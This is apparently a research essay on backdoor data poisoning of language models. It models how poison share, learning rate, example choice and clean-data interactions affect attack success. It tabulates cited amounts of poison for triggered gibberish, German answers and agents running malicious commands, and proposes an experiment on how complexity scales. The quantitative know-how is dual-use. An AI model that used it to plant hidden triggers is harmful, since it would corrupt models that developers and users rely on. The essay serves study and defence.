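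In the one-weight model, the attacker wants the poisoned loss to fall. At t = ε it has fallen from 1/2 to (1 − ε)²/2, a gain of roughly ε, the share of poison. The damage is proportional to ε², and with 1% poison the gain is about 200 times the damage. A law for the damage is therefore little help in predicting how well the attack works.

A rare trigger makes the difference more extreme. If the model has a second weight, b, that affects only inputs with the trigger, the clean loss is still t²/2 and the poisoned loss becomes (t + b − 1)²/2. Both are zero at t = 0 and b = 1, whatever the share of poisoned data, so the attack succeeds completely without raising the clean loss. The weight b is an example of the spare capacity Manoj and Blum describe. The square law does not cover this case because the theorem requires the clean loss to curve upwards in every direction, and it is flat along b.

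What limits the attack here is how long the model trains on the poison. Clean examples leave b alone, and each poisoned example moves it a fraction η (the learning rate) of the remaining distance, so after k poisoned examples

b ≈ 1 − e^(−ηk)

This formula includes neither the poisoned share nor the size of the dataset. It is the simplest derivation of a constant count, and it also predicts that reaching b = 0.8 takes about 1.6/η poisoned examples. Dividing the learning rate by 16 should therefore multiply the number needed by 16. In Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5-turbo runs, the number rose from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5. The toy model correctly predicts that the number needed does not depend on the amount of clean data, but it overestimates the effect of the learning rate by a factor of more than three.

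### Whether single examples add up

A more detailed approach is to estimate what each poisoned example would do and add up the results. An influence function is such an estimate. It uses the same approximation as the square law but applies it to one training example, z, and to any quantity m that depends on the weights, such as the log-odds of the attacker's answer after the trigger. Adding z to a training set of N examples changes m by about

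Δm ≈ −(1/N) ∇mᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

The last factor, ∇ℓ(z), is the gradient of the loss on the new example. H⁻¹ turns it into a movement of the weights, large where the clean loss is flat and small where it is steep, and ∇m converts that movement into a change in m. If this worked, it would be very close to the prediction that Draganov and colleagues asked for. For instance, if each poisoned example raised the log-odds by 0.02 and the attack needed a rise of 7, the attacker would need 350 examples, a number that could be calculated without training a poisoned model.

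The estimate can fail in two ways, which *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) calls precision loss and additivity loss. Precision loss means that the score for a single example is wrong, for instance because it relies on gradients at one point in training, which can be unreliable in deep networks. Additivity loss means that the sum of the scores is wrong, which can happen even when every score is right.

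The one-weight model shows the second kind. If a poisoned example has a hundredth of the weight of all the clean data, it moves t from 0 to 0.0099. A hundred such examples should then move it to 0.99, but they move it only to 0.5, since each has less left to do than the one before. More generally, the success rate R of a set of poisoned examples can be written as

R = c + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + …

where aᵢ is the effect of example i alone and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having both i and j. Two examples that teach the same thing have a negative bᵢⱼ. If each adds 10 points alone and bᵢⱼ is −8, together they add 12. Examples that complete each other have a positive one. Influence functions keep only the aᵢ, and measuring the rest is hopeless by brute force, because 900 candidate examples form about 400,000 pairs.

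Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with three backdoors. They kept the clean data, trigger, behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which poisoned examples they used. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. A formula that includes the number of poisoned examples but not their content can therefore be wrong by tens of percentage points, even if it fits one series of runs well.

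Some examples could simply be stronger than others, so that range does not by itself show that effects fail to add up. Better evidence is that optimizing an additive score too far can lower the true success rate. A predictor trained on the results of whole sets also chose sets that were 30 points more successful, on average, than those chosen with the best influence scores. Part of this advantage may come from the few hundred real training runs used to train the predictor, which the influence scores did not use, rather than from interactions between examples. Needing those runs also makes the method poorly suited to prediction in advance, at least where the first few hundred runs take most of the resources.

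Clean examples can also interact with poisoned ones. The German backdoor that Clarke and colleagues planted needed both, and they found the same effect in an image classifier. They attribute this to ambiguity in the poisoned examples. Every poisoned example contains both the trigger and the unusual behaviour, so the model may learn the behaviour as part of the task in general. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that the behaviour depends on the trigger. In the formula above, neither the poison nor the clean data contribute anything to the backdoor alone, and the whole effect comes from their interaction, so no score for individual examples could have predicted it.

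### Does a more complex behaviour need more poison?

Draganov and colleagues consider this the most important open question because safety researchers worry most about complex attacks, while good measurements exist only for simple ones. If the amount of poison needed rises steeply with an attack's complexity, an attacker who can plant only a few hundred documents may be unable to make a model scheme on their behalf.

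One objection is that the question combines how much poison is needed with whether the model is able to carry out the planted behaviour at all. A model that cannot scheme will not scheme for an attacker, however much poison it is trained on and however well the poison is designed. A failed attack may therefore mean that there was too little poison, or that no amount would have been enough. Either explanation could apply to the failed attack on safety training by Zhang and colleagues, who suspected that their models were too weak to learn the pattern.

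The existing results do seem to rise with complexity:

| Behaviour after the trigger | Stage poisoned | Amount of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | 250 documents | Succeeds at every model size |
| Answers in German | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples | Success rate above 80% |
| An agent also runs a malicious command | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 examples | Often reaches 90% |
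| An agent runs a malicious command | Pretraining, then clean training | 0.1% of tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents | Command appears in at least one of 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts |
| The same | The same | 0.01% of tokens, or roughly 50,000 documents | At most 1.4% of prompts |

The last two rows come from runs of a model with 4 billion weights in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They show that 200 times the amount of poison that planted gibberish was still too little for this attack. The 20.0% is the best of three runs, but the average of the three, 10.5%, is still far above 1.4%.

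The table is still weak evidence about complexity, because the rows also differ in the stage of training, the model, the length of the documents, the trigger, the definition of success and whether clean training followed. Any of these could matter as much as the behaviour, as the learning rate and the choice of examples did in other experiments.

Some results suggest, however, that how complex a behaviour sounds may not predict how much poison it needs. In emergent misalignment, GPT-4o learned a behaviour that would take far longer to describe than the insecure code in its training data. If the leading explanation is right, the poison only had to select a character that the model could already imitate. In that case, a behaviour may need little poison when the model can already produce it as a whole, even if a person would call it sophisticated, and more when the model has to assemble it from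 parts.

A better scale might be the number of demonstrations needed to teach the behaviour openly. Before any poisoning, researchers could fine-tune a clean copy of the model only on demonstrations without a trigger, and count how many it needs. This would give a number for what Draganov and colleagues could only call "hard". It would also address the objection about ability, because a behaviour that no number of demonstrations can teach is beyond the model.

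An experiment could settle the question using harmless behaviours that differ only in how many formatting rules the answer must follow, such as one, two, four or eight. The researchers would first test the clean model and keep only the behaviours it performs almost every time, so that failures would not reflect a lack of ability. They would then plant each behaviour with the same trigger, the same clean data and poisoned examples of the same length, adding poisoned examples until nine runs in ten succeed. They would repeat this in models of several sizes.

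If the required number of poisoned examples stayed the same from one rule to eight, complexity alone would not make the attack harder. If it rose in step with the number of open demonstrations needed to teach the behaviour, the difficulty of teaching the behaviour would explain the amount of poison, and a developer could estimate the danger of an attack without carrying it out. If it rose much faster, hiding a complex behaviour behind a trigger would itself require extra poison. The researchers could also test prediction by fitting a curve to the results for one, two and four rules and publishing its estimate for eight before they train the last models.
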